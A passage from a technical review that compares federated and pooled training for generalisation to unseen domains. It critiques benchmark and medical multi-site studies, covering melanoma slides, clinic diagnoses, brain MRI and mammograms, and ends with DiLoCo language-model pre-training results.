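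Stronger pooled methods close most of the gap. Mixup, which trains on blends of two examples, and CORAL both reached 94.0% on the pooled Camelyon17 data. That is about one point below federated ERM, with a standard deviation of around one point.

The pooled ERM score depends heavily on the set-up. Koh and colleagues' pooled ERM model scored 70.3% at the same test hospital, 20 points less than Bai and colleagues' model. The 4.5-point gain from federation is small by comparison, and further tuning of the pooled model might remove it. Bai and colleagues list only one step size for ERM on each data set, so the pooled and federated models apparently shared it. The best step size can differ a lot between pooled and federated models, as the mind-wandering study shows.

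### Losses from splitting the data and from separating domains

The evenly mixed sites also help to explain the losses. Comparing them with pooled training shows the effect of splitting the data among 100 copies of the model, and comparing them with separate sites shows the effect of keeping the domains apart.

| Data set | Change from splitting the data | Change from separating domains |
|---|---|---|
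| Py150 | 0.0 | −4.2 |
| IWildCam | −4.5 | −10.2 |
| CelebA | −16.3 | −16.0 |
| CivilComments | −18.2 | −3.4 |

Separating the domains did not clearly help on any of the seven data sets. The largest increase was 0.6 points on PACS, well within the variation between runs. On IWildCam and Py150, most of the drop in performance came from separating the domains, which fits the idea that client drift does more harm when sites differ more.

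On CivilComments, most of the loss appeared even when all sites had the same mix of data. Bai and colleagues also tested the models on further data from the training domains, where the federated model reached only 62% of the pooled model's score with mixed sites and 53% with separate ones. The federated model therefore did badly on familiar data too, probably because it had not trained for long enough.

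For IWildCam, the same kind of ratio reportedly falls from 87% with mixed sites to 57% with separate ones. However, these figures exactly match the ratios of the scores on unseen cameras in the main results, so they may not measure performance on familiar cameras.

### The same method on pooled data

Several federated methods beat pooled ERM on CelebA and CivilComments, even though federated ERM did badly there. Comparing each with its own pooled version gives a different picture:

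| Data set and federated method | Federated | Pooled ERM | Pooled version of the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, AFL, separate domains | 82.8% | 76.9% | 86.9% (Group DRO) |
| CelebA, CORAL, mixed sites | 81.3% | 76.9% | 85.2% |
| CivilComments, MMD, mixed sites | 63.4% | 54.1% | 65.2% |
| CivilComments, AFL, mixed sites | 55.2% | 54.1% | 63.8% (Group DRO) |

On CelebA, AFL scored six points higher than ERM trained on pooled data. Group DRO, which has the same worst-case objective as AFL, scored four points higher than AFL when trained on pooled data. The gain over ERM therefore came from the objective, and federated training reduced it.

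Camelyon17 is again the exception. With mixed sites, five of the six centralised methods did better in the federation than on pooled data. Group DRO rose from 91.9% to 94.7% and IRM from 91.2% to 94.8%, while Mixup and CORAL, both already at 94.0%, gained less than a point. Fish fell from 92.2% to 88.1%. Since the five methods that improved are so different and all ended up near 95%, the cause is probably something they share in the federation, such as averaging, rather than anything specific to ERM.

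### The four specialised methods

Bai and colleagues conclude that none of FedDG, FedADG, FedSR and FedGMA outperforms federated ERM. This is true overall, though their tables contain some exceptions. These are the scores with separate domains, in percent. FedDG and FedADG work only on images, so they have no scores on the two text data sets.

| Data set | ERM | FedDG | FedADG | FedSR | FedGMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
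| Camelyon17 | 94.8 | 86.9 | 92.6 | 92.5 | 81.5 |
| PACS | 95.4 | 94.3 | 93.5 | 53.7 | 72.4 |
| IWildCam | 19.6 | 16.7 | 16.4 | 8.6 | 9.1 |
| Py150 | 64.1 | – | – | 44.5 | 60.0 |
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 85.6 | 78.5 | 83.1 | 83.7 |
| CelebA | 44.6 | 46.4 | 60.0 | 38.3 | 48.7 |
| CivilComments | 32.5 | – | – | 31.9 | 20.0 |

The clearest exceptions are FedADG, which beat ERM by 15 points on CelebA, and FedDG, which beat it by about two on FEMNIST. Neither result is good evidence of better domain generalisation, because CelebA's test groups also appear in training and FEMNIST's new writers were hardly a new domain. Bai and colleagues found that adding the FEMNIST test writers' data to training did not improve pooled ERM. On the four data sets with a real shift to new domains, the specialised methods never beat ERM when the domains were separate. With $\lambda=0.1$, FedADG beat ERM on IWildCam by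 0.6 points, which is less than the variation between FedADG's runs.

These results are much worse than those in earlier tests. FedADG beat FedAvg by 4.4 points on PACS with ResNet-18 in its original three-site tests, but here it was almost two points behind. FedSR gained 2.7 points over FedAvg in Park and colleagues' 30-site tests, but here it was more than 40 points behind. Bai and colleagues say that FedADG is difficult to optimise because it has many settings. They tried eight combinations of settings for each method, which may be too few for FedADG. But a hospital federation would face the same difficulty, and it would have no labelled data from the new hospital to guide the tuning.

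The specialised methods can also take much longer to train. One round on Camelyon17 took 845 seconds with ERM, 6,567 with FedSR, 9,945 with FedADG and 15,784 with FedDG. Bai and colleagues kept the total amount of training the same for all methods, but ERM could have completed about 18 rounds in the time FedDG needed for one.

### More sites and fewer rounds

In a separate experiment, Bai and colleagues varied the number of sites from 1 to 200 on PACS, CelebA and Camelyon17. Accuracy on unseen domains fell from around 90% to as low as 10% for some methods. On PACS, most of the domain generalisation methods got much worse beyond ten sites, and FedADG and FedSR failed beyond 20. ERM and FedDG stayed fairly stable.

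This drop probably reflects too little training as well as differences between sites. On PACS, training ran for 50 rounds regardless of the number of sites, with one pass over the local data per round. The training set had about 5,000 cartoons and sketches. In batches of 32, for example, a single site would take about 7,850 steps over all 50 rounds. With 200 sites, each site has about 25 images and takes one step per round, so the shared model gets only 50 steps of training. The centralised methods also did badly with many sites when every site had the same mix of domains, which suggests undertraining too.

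Bai and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 sites for future tests, which is sensible for a federation of small clinics or phones. A group of five large hospitals has fewer sites and much more data at each one, so its losses from federation might be smaller than those in the benchmark.

They also varied the number of rounds on PACS with 100 sites, keeping total computing fixed, so halving the rounds doubled the local training in each one. As they reduced the number of rounds, accuracy on the unseen domain rose and then fell for most methods, peaking at about ten rounds. On familiar domains, theory predicts that more frequent averaging helps.

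Bai and colleagues suggest that long local training may act as implicit regularisation. The result fits the two-site example, where extra local steps moved the model away from the pooled optimum and helped on some unseen domains but not on others. But it is only weak evidence for a general benefit, because it comes from one data set and one test domain. The best number of rounds was also judged on the test data, which a real federation would not have when choosing how often to average.

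### Benchmarks from 2026

Recent comparisons on matched data mostly favour pooled training. The healthcare benchmark *Med-MMFL* sets aside its test data before dividing the rest among sites, which avoids the problem in the MERGE study. It compares one pooled score per data set with the best of 18 to 42 federated scores, from six algorithms and several ways of dividing the data. Picking the best of so many favours federation, yet pooled training still won on four of the five data sets:

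| Data set | Pooled | Best federated result |
|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour outlines | 84.9 | 84.1 |
| Chest X-rays | 92.4 | 84.8 |
| Matching patients' records across data types | 41.4 | 38.1 |
| Questions about pathology images | 87.1 | 87.9 |
| Questions about health records and X-rays | 52.4 | 51.6 |

Federation came out ahead on the pathology questions, but only six of the 18 federated scores beat the pooled one. Plain FedAvg scored between 86.9 and 87.2 depending on how the data was divided, practically the same as pooled training. Such a small difference is weak evidence that varied local updates lead to flatter minima. The test data also comes from the same sources as the training data, so the benchmark shows little about unseen domains.

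*FedAvg for HAR* (2026), a study of human activity recognition, reports 0.81 accuracy for FedAvg on a global test set, 0.08 below pooled training. After each site fine-tuned the shared model on its own data, accuracy on that site's data rose above 0.8, but accuracy on the global test set fell to between 0.55 and 0.70. A federation that wants a model for new sites should therefore test the shared model before any site fine-tunes it.

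### Losses on familiar domains that shrink on new ones

Two earlier studies found results more favourable to federation. In *FedVLN*, Zhou and Wang (2022) trained agents to follow written instructions through realistic 3D models of buildings. Each of the 61 training buildings was a site, and 11 other buildings were the unseen domains. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the agent stopped within three metres of its destination. Envdrop and CLIP-ViL are two kinds of agent, and some versions also trained on instructions written by another model.

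| Agent | Seen buildings, pooled | Seen buildings, federated | Unseen buildings, pooled | Unseen buildings, federated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envdrop | 56.1 | 51.2 | 44.5 | 47.5 |
| Envdrop, extra instructions | 64.1 | 62.0 | 49.9 | 51.3 |
| CLIP-ViL | 62.9 | 60.6 | 53.6 | 53.4 |
| CLIP-ViL, extra instructions | 66.8 | 64.6 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

In seen buildings, the federated agents scored 2 to 5 points lower than the agents trained on pooled data. In unseen buildings, federated Envdrop scored 1.4 to 3.0 points higher than its pooled version, and federated CLIP-ViL scored almost the same as its own. Federated training also lowered the scores of the models that wrote the extra instructions, measured by similarity to human instructions, by about two points in seen buildings but raised them by 1.3 in unseen ones.

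Zhou and Wang explain that pooled training can overfit the seen buildings more easily. Regularisation should produce this pattern, but not the lower training loss in the mind-wandering study. However, Zhou and Wang trained all agents until convergence instead of giving both sides the same amount of computation, and 11 buildings are a small sample. They also didn't test a pooled agent with weight averaging or federation over shuffled buildings. Stopping the pooled training earlier might have produced the same trade-off.

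Back de Luca and colleagues found a similar pattern on PACS. They split photographs, art paintings and cartoons among 12 sites, four for each domain, and used sketches as the unseen domain. Federated training was slightly less accurate than pooled training on the three training domains but significantly more accurate on sketches. Each site took 200 local steps per round, so the models could diverge before they were averaged. The experiment had only one unseen domain, and a pooled model with weight averaging might have improved as much on sketches.

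## Results at hospitals and clinics that supplied no training data

Bai and colleagues simulated large federations by splitting a few domains into as many as 200 sites. Several medical studies instead divide their data by hospital and test the models at hospitals that took no part in training, which is closer to what a real group of hospitals would do. But half of these studies test at only one external hospital, where a difference of one or two points can easily be chance.

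### Melanoma slides from a sixth hospital

Haggenmüller, Schmitt and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning for Decentralized Artificial Intelligence in Melanoma Diagnostics*, trained models to tell invasive melanomas from moles on microscope slides. Of the six German university hospitals in the study, five supplied 586 lesions for training and another 103 for a holdout test. The sixth supplied 336 lesions, which were used only for the external test.

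The researchers compared three ways of using the five hospitals' data: a pooled model trained on all of it at once, a federated model that used size-weighted averaging and was simulated on one computer, and an ensemble of five models, one per hospital. All of them were ResNet18 networks pre-trained on ordinary photographs. Each approach had the same tuning budget, and the researchers chose the settings using part of the training data, so the sixth hospital had no influence on the settings.

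These are the AUROCs, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 95% intervals:

| Model | Holdout, hospitals 1–5 | External, hospital 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.9024 (0.8379–0.9565) | 0.9045 (0.8701–0.9331) |
| Federated | 0.8579 (0.7693–0.9299) | 0.9126 (0.8810–0.9412) |
| Ensemble | 0.8867 (0.8103–0.9481) | 0.9227 (0.8941–0.9479) |

The pooled model did best at the hospitals it had trained on but worst at the new one, hospital 6, where the federated model beat it by 0.0081. The federated model did worst on the holdout set.

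Every model did at least as well at Hospital 6 as on the holdout, so Hospital 6 was not a hard test. Its patients had a different mix of melanoma types, but all six hospitals' slides were scanned with the same model of scanner, which removes one of the usual differences between hospitals.

The models also differed in a practical way that AUROC does not show, because it measures how well a model ranks lesions and does not depend on the threshold for calling one a melanoma. At the thresholds used in the study, the federated model detected 80.9% of the melanomas at hospital 6 and missed about 27, while the pooled model detected 93.7% and missed about 9. But the federated model wrongly flagged only about 34 moles, compared with about 63 for the pooled model. A hospital could lower the federated model's threshold to miss fewer melanomas, but it would need some labelled cases of its own to choose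 the new threshold.

### Why the P value is so small

Haggenmüller and colleagues report P < .001 for the federated model's lead of 0.0081, even though the two models' confidence intervals overlap almost completely. The difference can still be real because both models rated the same 336 lesions. An unusually difficult sample would lower both scores, so the difference between them can be more certain than either score.

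However, the small P value seems to come from how the researchers ran the test. They drew 1,000 bootstrap samples (random resamples of the same lesions with replacement), calculated both models' AUROCs on each, and then appear to have applied a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to the 1,000 pairs of scores. This test treats every pair as an independent observation, although all the pairs come from the same 336 lesions. Drawing 10,000 resamples instead would make P even smaller without adding any patients.

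The reported intervals allow a rough check. They imply standard errors of about 0.0154 for the federated model and 0.0161 for the pooled one. If the two estimates have correlation $r$, the standard error of their difference is

$$\sqrt{0.0154^2 + 0.0161^2 - 2r\times0.0154\times0.0161}.$$

With $r=0.5$, this is about 0.016, twice the observed difference. An ordinary test would then give P of about 0.6, and the pooled model would come out ahead in roughly 30% of the resamples. A Wilcoxon test on 1,000 pairs that split 70 to 30 would still give P far below .001. The difference would be significant at the 5% level only if $r$ were at least about 0.97, which would be remarkably high for two separately trained models.

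The pooled model's lead on the holdout is larger, at 0.0445, but the holdout had only 103 lesions. Assuming $r=0.5$ again, the lead is about 1.2 standard errors, so the change in the models' ranking between the two tests could also be due to chance.

*Multicenter Privacy‐Preserving Federated Models for Predicting Postoperative Delirium and Acute Kidney Injury* uses DeLong's test, which is designed for two models scored on the same patients. At one participating centre, the federated model had an AUROC of 0.728 and the local model 0.683. The difference of 0.045 is more than five times the one at hospital 6, and the test gave P = .667.

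None of these tests accounts for randomness in training. Haggenmüller and colleagues trained one model of each kind, and a second run with different random choices might have changed how the models ranked.

### Pooled models with one hospital missing

A hospital may agree to join a federation but refuse to hand over its slides. To represent this case, Haggenmüller and colleagues trained five more pooled models, each without data from one of the five training hospitals.

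| Hospital left out | Its slides | Holdout AUROC | External AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 0.9139 | 0.8868 |
| 2 | 97 | 0.8874 | 0.8941 |
| 3 | 107 | 0.8675 | 0.8831 |
| 4 | 178 | 0.8851 | 0.8670 |
| 5 | 236 | 0.8710 | 0.8296 |

At hospital 6, the federated model beat all five, by between 0.019 and 0.083. This is evidence for the modest claim that federation helps by letting a model train on more data. The full pooled model also beat all five, and its external score differed from the federated model's by only 0.0081. Leaving any one hospital out of the pooled model lowered its external score by more than that, and leaving out the largest lowered it by 0.075. If these figures are roughly right, including all the hospitals matters much more than whether their data is pooled.

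On the holdout, all five smaller pooled models beat the federated one. The model trained without hospital 1 also beat the full pooled model, even though it had less data and the test included hospital 1. That is probably noise, which suggests that a difference of 0.01 means little with 103 lesions.

Haggenmüller and colleagues suggest that the federated model had not fully converged, which may have slightly regularised it. This would fit its low holdout score. If they are right, stopping the pooled training earlier should give the same benefit, but they did not report such a run.

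The ensemble had the best external score, although its five models exchanged nothing during training. Another possible explanation is therefore that averaging models with different errors was enough to beat the pooled model. The study has no weight-averaged pooled model, so it can't separate the effect of averaging from that of the rest of the federated procedure.

### Small clinics in Tanzania and Rwanda

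*Federated modular clinical decision support networks for collaborative learning in resource-limited settings*, published in July 2026, reports a stronger result for federation. Trottet and colleagues analysed records of children's visits to primary care clinics in Tanzania and Rwanda, where health workers used a decision-support tool called ePOCT+. The models predicted eight diagnoses, including malaria, anaemia and pneumonia, from 30 variables. Thirty clinics with at most 500 patients each supplied the training data. Another 18, chosen at random, served only as external test sites.

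The main federated model, FedMoDN, consists of small modules, because clinics don't all record the same things:

1. The model starts each patient with a state vector of zeros, which will hold its summary of the patient.
2. For every variable that the clinic recorded, a module for that variable takes the current state and the new value and produces an updated state. If a variable is missing, the model skips its module.
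3. A separate module for each diagnosis turns the state into a probability.
4. After local training, the server averages each module over the clinics that trained it, and every clinic counts equally.

The pooled baseline was the same modular network, MoDN, trained on the combined records of all 30 clinics. A second federated model, FedMLP, was an ordinary network that filled in missing values with averages and used FedProx's penalty for moving far from the shared model.

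Trottet and colleagues measured performance by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases the model finds. AUPRC summarises the trade-off between them across all thresholds. It is more informative than accuracy for rare diagnoses, where a model that always predicts "no" is right most of the time.

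At the 18 external clinics, FedMoDN averaged 0.80 and FedMLP 0.77. Both outperformed the pooled model, FedMoDN by roughly three points or more. At the participating clinics, FedMoDN and the pooled model performed about equally. Bai and colleagues found the same pattern on the Camelyon17 tumour slides. This is better evidence than a federated model that gains at new sites while losing at familiar ones, because it makes poor optimisation a less likely explanation for the pooled model's lower scores at the external clinics.

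Only FedMoDN and pooled MoDN are directly comparable. FedMLP differs from pooled MoDN in architecture, handling of missing values and training method, and the study describes no pooled version of FedMLP. FedMLP's lead therefore can't be attributed to federation.

Trottet and colleagues offer two explanations. Federated updates are noisier, which may act as regularisation, and weighting clinics equally stops the largest ones from dominating the model. They did not test either explanation separately from federation itself. A pooled baseline with balanced sampling would have tested the effect of equal weights, and a federation over shuffled patients would have tested the effect of noisy updates.

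Equal weights may matter less here than in a federation with one very large hospital. If the 30 clinics had 250 patients on average, for example, the largest could have made up at most 6.7% of the pooled data, compared with a 3.3% share under equal weights. Equal weights would matter more if many clinics had only a few dozen patients.

The statistical test is also limited. The researchers trained five versions of each model in five-fold cross-validation and applied a paired t-test to the five differences. Any two versions shared three quarters of their training records, so the differences weren't independent. All five versions were tested at the same 18 clinics. The test therefore gives some information about variation between training runs, but little about how the result would change at 18 other clinics.

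The labels also make this an unusual case of domain generalisation, because they are diagnoses that ePOCT+ itself produced by following fixed rules. For example, diarrhoea for less than 14 days leads to a diagnosis of acute diarrhoea. The researchers left out many of the variables that these rules use, and a test with a simple decision tree suggested that the rules did not account for most of the models' performance. Still, the link between symptoms and diagnosis should be much the same at every clinic, with differences mainly in the mix of illnesses and in which variables were recorded. Generalising to hospitals whose doctors diagnose differently would be harder, and averaging models is less likely to work there.

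### Blood cells, breast scans and heart scans

Three smaller comparisons also tested models on data from unseen hospitals. *MORPHFED* (Ansah, Ruffell and colleagues, 2026) trained white blood cell classifiers on images from two centres and tested them on 12,992 images from a hospital in Barcelona. On the Barcelona images, balanced accuracy, which counts each cell type equally, was 67% for two federated methods and 64% for pooled training. On test images from the two training centres, it was 67% for pooled training and 58% for the best federated method.

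One of the two methods, FedMedian, takes the median of each model weight across sites instead of the mean. With only two sites, the median is the mean, so FedMedian is the same as FedAvg with both sites counted equally. The centres had about 9,300 and 9,000 images of the cell types they shared, so counting them by size would probably have made almost no difference. Yet with one of the two networks, FedMedian scored 2.1 points higher than FedAvg on the training centres' images. If the two methods were practically identical, that gap came from variation between runs, and the three-point lead in Barcelona is not much larger.

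The lead also varied by cell type. For band neutrophils, an immature type of white cell, the F1 score rose from 0.30 with pooled training to 0.62 with FedMedian. For metamyelocytes, which are rarer and even less mature, it fell from 0.30 to 0.02.

In *Swarm learning with weak supervision enables automatic breast cancer detection*, Saldanha, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used swarm learning, a variant of federated training in which the sites average their models without a central server. In the experiment that compared it with pooled training, all the training data came from one American hospital. The researchers divided its patients randomly and unequally among three computers, then tested the models on 422 patients in Aachen, Germany. Swarm learning had an AUROC of 0.770 and pooled training 0.742, each with an uncertainty of 0.02 to 0.03.

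The three computers' data differed only in amount and by chance, so differences between hospitals can't have caused this lead. If the lead is real, it must come from local steps, averaging or some other difference in training. This explanation agrees with Bai and colleagues' Camelyon17 result, where federation did equally well whether hospitals were mixed or kept separate. Saldanha and colleagues also trained across real hospitals in three countries, but there they compared swarm learning with local models.

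The third comparison, *Federated Learning for Cross-Modality Medical Image Segmentation via Augmentation-Driven Generalization* (2026), tested models that outline parts of the heart on CT and MRI scans. Training used GIN, an augmentation that randomly changes image intensities so that the model relies less on how a particular scanner renders tissue. At an unseen MRI centre, the federated and pooled models essentially tied, with Dice scores of 0.7956 and 0.7937. At an unseen CT centre, the federated model scored only about 0.89, or 92.4% of the pooled model's 0.9630.

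Without GIN, the pooled model scored 0.7107 on the unseen MRI scans. The augmentation added about eight points to that score, and federation added another 0.2. If the researchers had used GIN only in the federated model, federation would have seemed to add more than eight points.

### Brain age at 19 unseen sites

*FedDAPL* had the most training runs of these studies, and its plain federated models did worse than its pooled models. The models estimated age from brain MRI scans. Fifteen sites supplied 1,587 training scans, which the researchers divided among five clients with three sites each. One client held about 60% of the scans. The test used 594 scans from 19 other sites. Pooled models trained for 75 passes over the data, and federated models for 15 rounds of five passes each.

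The table gives the average error in years over ten runs, so lower is better.

| Training | Error at unseen sites |
|---|---|
| Pooled DANN | 5.12 ± 0.21 |
| FedDAPL | 5.62 ± 0.34 |
| Pooled ERM | 5.70 ± 0.34 |
| FedAvg | 6.25 ± 0.25 |
| Federated DANN without FedDAPL's penalty | 7.28 ± 1.19 |

FedAvg's error was 0.55 years higher than pooled ERM's. If the ranges are standard deviations over the ten runs, the standard error of this difference is about 0.13 years, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain it.

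With pooled data, DANN's adversarial training reduced the error by 0.58 years. In a federation, each client's discriminator, the network that predicts which site a scan came from, is trained only on that client's sites. It therefore never learns to tell them from other clients' sites, and its feedback is of little use. The unpenalised version did worse than FedAvg and varied widely between runs.

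*FedDAPL* adds a penalty that keeps each local discriminator close to the shared one:

$$\frac{\mu}{2}\,\|\theta_{d,k}-\theta_{d,\text{global}}\|^2.$$

$\theta_{d,k}$ are the weights of client $k$'s discriminator, $\theta_{d,\text{global}}$ are the discriminator weights the server sent at the start of the round, and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty, which applies only to the discriminator. With this penalty, federated DANN's error was 0.63 years lower than FedAvg's, which closes a little over half of the 1.13-year gap between FedAvg and pooled DANN. The paper reports a 22% reduction, but its figures give 10%. The 22% roughly matches the reduction relative to federated DANN without the penalty.

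FedDAPL's lead over pooled ERM, 0.08 years, is well within the variation between runs. The lead also depends on $\mu$. The best value was 40, and with $\mu$ at 20 or 100 the error was 5.88 or 5.89 years, slightly worse than pooled ERM. The researchers compared these values on the same unseen sites that they used for the final result, but a real federation would have to choose $\mu$ without seeing those sites.

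The fairest comparison is between the two versions of adversarial training, DANN on pooled scans and FedDAPL on federated ones, and DANN's error was half a year lower. A federation that can't pool its scans still has good reason to use FedDAPL instead of FedAvg. But a group with pooled scans would do better to train DANN on them directly.

### Film and digital mammograms

Some studies that seem to compare generalisation across hospitals test at sites that supplied training data. They measure how well one shared model serves the participating sites, not how well it works at new sites.

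In *Performance of federated versus centralized learning for mammography classification*, Ali, Müller and colleagues (2026) set up a federation of two sites, one with 2,864 scanned film mammograms and the other with 16,370 digital ones. The models classified lesions as benign or malignant, and the test images came from the same two collections. The table gives AUROCs for ResNet-50, averaged over three runs.

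| Training | Film | Digital |
|---|---|---|
| Local model for that type of image | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Pooled | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| FedAvg | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| Pooled, similar numbers of film and digital images | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| FedAvg, similar numbers of film and digital images | 0.68 | 0.83 |

FedAvg did worse on film than both pooled training and the film site's own model. The film site had only 15% of the images, so its model got only 15% of the weight in the average. When Ali and colleagues reduced the digital collection to about the size of the film collection, FedAvg gained six points on film but lost 12 on digital images. Pooled training on the same reduced data lost only two points on digital images. So unequal sizes explain part of the loss on film, but equal sizes didn't make federation as good as pooling. The reduction also raised the share of malignant cases in the digital collection from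 12% to 78%, which may have made the two sites' models harder to combine.

In a further control, film images were randomly divided between the two sites, and FedAvg scored 0.75 against 0.73 for pooled training. With only digital images, the scores were 0.97 and 0.96. Federation did no harm when both sites held the same kind of image, so the loss came from keeping film and digital images at separate sites.

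The study tested only the local models on a kind of image they had not been trained on. The model trained on digital mammograms scored 0.52 on film, and the model trained on film scored 0.53 on digital images, both barely better than guessing. Testing how well the federated and pooled models generalise would require mammograms from a third source.

### Other tests at participating sites

In *Federated Voxel Scene Graph for Intracranial Hemorrhage*, Sanner, Stieber and colleagues (2024) found that FedAvg detected slightly more of the bleeds on head CT scans than pooled training did (60.5% against 57.5%, with ranges of about ten points on each figure). Both models trained on all four of the study's data sets, and the test scans came from the same four. Only models trained on a single data set were tested on data sets they had not seen. They found 52.8% of the bleeds in their own data set and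 44.9% in the other three.

Sanner and colleagues suggest that federation helped because it gave the data sets equal weight, or because combining updates from four sites worked like a larger batch. Both explanations could be tested with pooled data, the first by balanced sampling and the second by increasing the batch size, but the study includes neither test. Pooled training also remained ahead in one of the later steps, in which the models received the correct locations of the bleeds and had to identify how each affected nearby structures. The best pooled model found 71.1% of these relations, and the best FedAvg model found 68.8%.

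In one version of its brain-tumour federation, the healthcare benchmark *Med-MMFL* divides the scans by which of five centres supplied them. The best federated method there had a Dice score of 82.4, compared with 84.9 for pooled training. This division is realistic, but the test doesn't hold out a centre.

Burkhart and colleagues tested their intensive-care models on new patients from the three health systems that had supplied the training data, so FedAvg's deficit of 0.011 to 0.024 AUROC applies to systems that took part in training. They also trained a federated model at two systems and tested it at the third, but they had no pooled model from the same two systems to compare it with.

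They also varied how often the systems averaged their models. Mean AUROC was 0.767 when the systems averaged only once, at the end, 0.779 with five rounds, and 0.781 with either 10 or 50 rounds, so more frequent averaging did not close the gap to pooled training. All these models were trained for a single pass over the data, and longer training might have changed the comparison.

### Winners, margins and untested explanations

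The first table covers tests at unseen sites, and the second covers tests at participating sites. For each result, the last column lists explanations that the study did not test separately.

| Study | Unseen test sites | Winner | Margin | Untested explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haggenmüller and colleagues | 1 hospital | Federated over pooled; ensemble best | 0.008 AUROC | Chance, early stopping, weight averaging |
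| Trottet and colleagues | 18 clinics | Federated | About 0.03 AUPRC or more | Equal clinic weights, noisy updates, weight averaging |
| Ansah and colleagues | 1 hospital | Federated | 3 points of balanced accuracy | Variation between runs, weight averaging |
| Saldanha and colleagues | 1 hospital | Swarm learning | 0.028 AUROC | Chance, local steps, weight averaging |
| *Federated Learning for Cross-Modality Medical Image Segmentation via Augmentation-Driven Generalization* | 1 MRI centre, 1 CT centre | Tie on MRI, pooled on CT | 0.002 and about 0.07 Dice | Client drift between CT and MRI sites |
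| *FedDAPL* | 19 sites | Pooled | 0.55 years (ERM over FedAvg), 0.50 years (DANN over FedDAPL) | One client's 60% share of the data |

| Study | Winner at participating sites | Margin | Untested explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | Pooled | 0.08 AUROC on film, 0.02 on digital | Separate tuning of step sizes |
| Sanner and colleagues | Federated | 3 points of recall | Equal data set weights, larger effective batch |
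| *Med-MMFL* | Pooled on four of five data sets | 0.8 to 7.6 points | Flat minima, for the one federated win |
| Burkhart and colleagues | Pooled | 0.011 to 0.024 AUROC | Too little training |

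## Results in language-model pre-training

Language models allow similar comparisons on billions of words. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text. Here, a domain is a kind of text, such as court opinions, emails or computer code. Researchers usually report the average loss per token or its exponential, the perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 20 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens, so a lower perplexity is better.

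### Averaging with an outer optimiser

The usual way to train a large language model is data-parallel training, which spreads each batch over many processors and averages their gradients at every step. This method, the pooled baseline here, needs very fast links between the processors. DiLoCo avoids that need by letting groups of processors, called workers, train separately for many steps.

Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, describe DiLoCo as a version of FedOpt, a general framework from federated learning. Each round begins as in FedAvg: $K$ workers start from the shared weights $w_t$ and train separately, and worker $k$ ends at $w^k$. The workers then average their changes,

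$$\Delta = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (w_t - w^k),$$

and an outer optimiser treats $\Delta$ as a gradient and uses it to update $w_t$.

If the outer optimiser takes a plain step of size $\eta_{\text{out}}$, the new weights are $w_t - \eta_{\text{out}}\Delta$. With $\eta_{\text{out}}=1$, this is the average of the workers' weights, which is FedAvg with every worker counted equally. DiLoCo adds momentum, which carries over part of the change from earlier rounds. If the change is the same in every round, the usual momentum of 0.9 eventually makes the step ten times as large. The outer optimiser can therefore affect training even when there is only one worker and nothing to average.

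### DiLoCo with a single worker

*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* compares data-parallel training with DiLoCo on C4, a collection of web pages. Both methods processed the same amount of text, and DiLoCo's workers took 30 local steps per round. The researchers tuned the step size and batch size separately for each method on models of up to 2.4 billion parameters, then extrapolated the settings for the two largest models from smaller ones. The table gives the loss on held-out pages from C4.

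| Parameters | Data-parallel | 1 worker | 2 workers | 4 workers | 8 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | 3.482 | 3.508 | 3.554 | 3.621 |
| 550 million | 2.653 | 2.645 | 2.657 | 2.673 | 2.698 |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.317 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | 2.219 | 2.220 | 2.230 | – |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | 2.086 | 2.086 | 2.096 | – |

At 2.4 billion parameters, training with a single worker reached a loss 0.009 lower than data-parallel training. This gain must come from the outer optimiser, because a single worker has no other copies to average with. Splitting the work between two workers reduced the gain by 0.006, to 0.003, and with eight workers the loss was 0.025 higher than with data-parallel training. Perplexity was 10.24 for data-parallel training and 10.15, 10.21 and 10.50 for one, two and eight workers. Because the two-worker model did worse than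 the single-worker model, its small lead over data-parallel training is not evidence that averaging separate copies helps.

Splitting does less harm in larger models. With eight workers, the loss was 3.9% higher than with data-parallel training at 35 million parameters, but only 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion. Jian and Liu likewise found that client drift affects wider networks less.

At 4 and 10 billion parameters, one and two workers did almost equally well. The differences between them were smaller than the effect of the settings, which the researchers extrapolated in two ways. At 10 billion parameters, the single worker's loss was 2.086 with one set of settings and 2.103 with the other. The loss of 2.103 is higher than that of data-parallel training.

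All the workers trained on the same corpus, and the test pages came from it too, so these losses don't measure performance on unseen domains. Question-answering tasks are a slightly better test of this, because their text differs from ordinary web pages. The single worker scored higher than data-parallel training on these tasks in nearly all settings.

Douillard and colleagues tested a streaming version of DiLoCo with two workers, which exchange a few layers at a time. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on Dolma, a larger collection of text. The tasks were HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest ending to a description), PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and ARC-Easy (school science questions). These are the accuracies, in percent:

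| Training text | Method | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 billion tokens | Data-parallel | 42.09 | 67.35 | 40.42 |
| 25 billion tokens | Streaming DiLoCo | 42.08 | 67.46 | 38.42 |
| 100 billion tokens | Data-parallel | 49.78 | 69.15 | 44.03 |
| 100 billion tokens | Streaming DiLoCo | 49.98 | 69.96 | 44.03 |
| 250 billion tokens | Data-parallel | 53.86 | 70.45 | 44.21 |
| 250 billion tokens | Streaming DiLoCo | 54.24 | 71.38 | 41.92 |

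The two methods nearly tied with 250 billion tokens, as data-parallel training averaged 56.2% over the three tasks and DiLoCo averaged 55.8%. DiLoCo was behind only on ARC-Easy, which *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* also found to be a noisy test. DiLoCo's clear advantage is that its workers exchanged 400 times less data.

### Photon's lower perplexity

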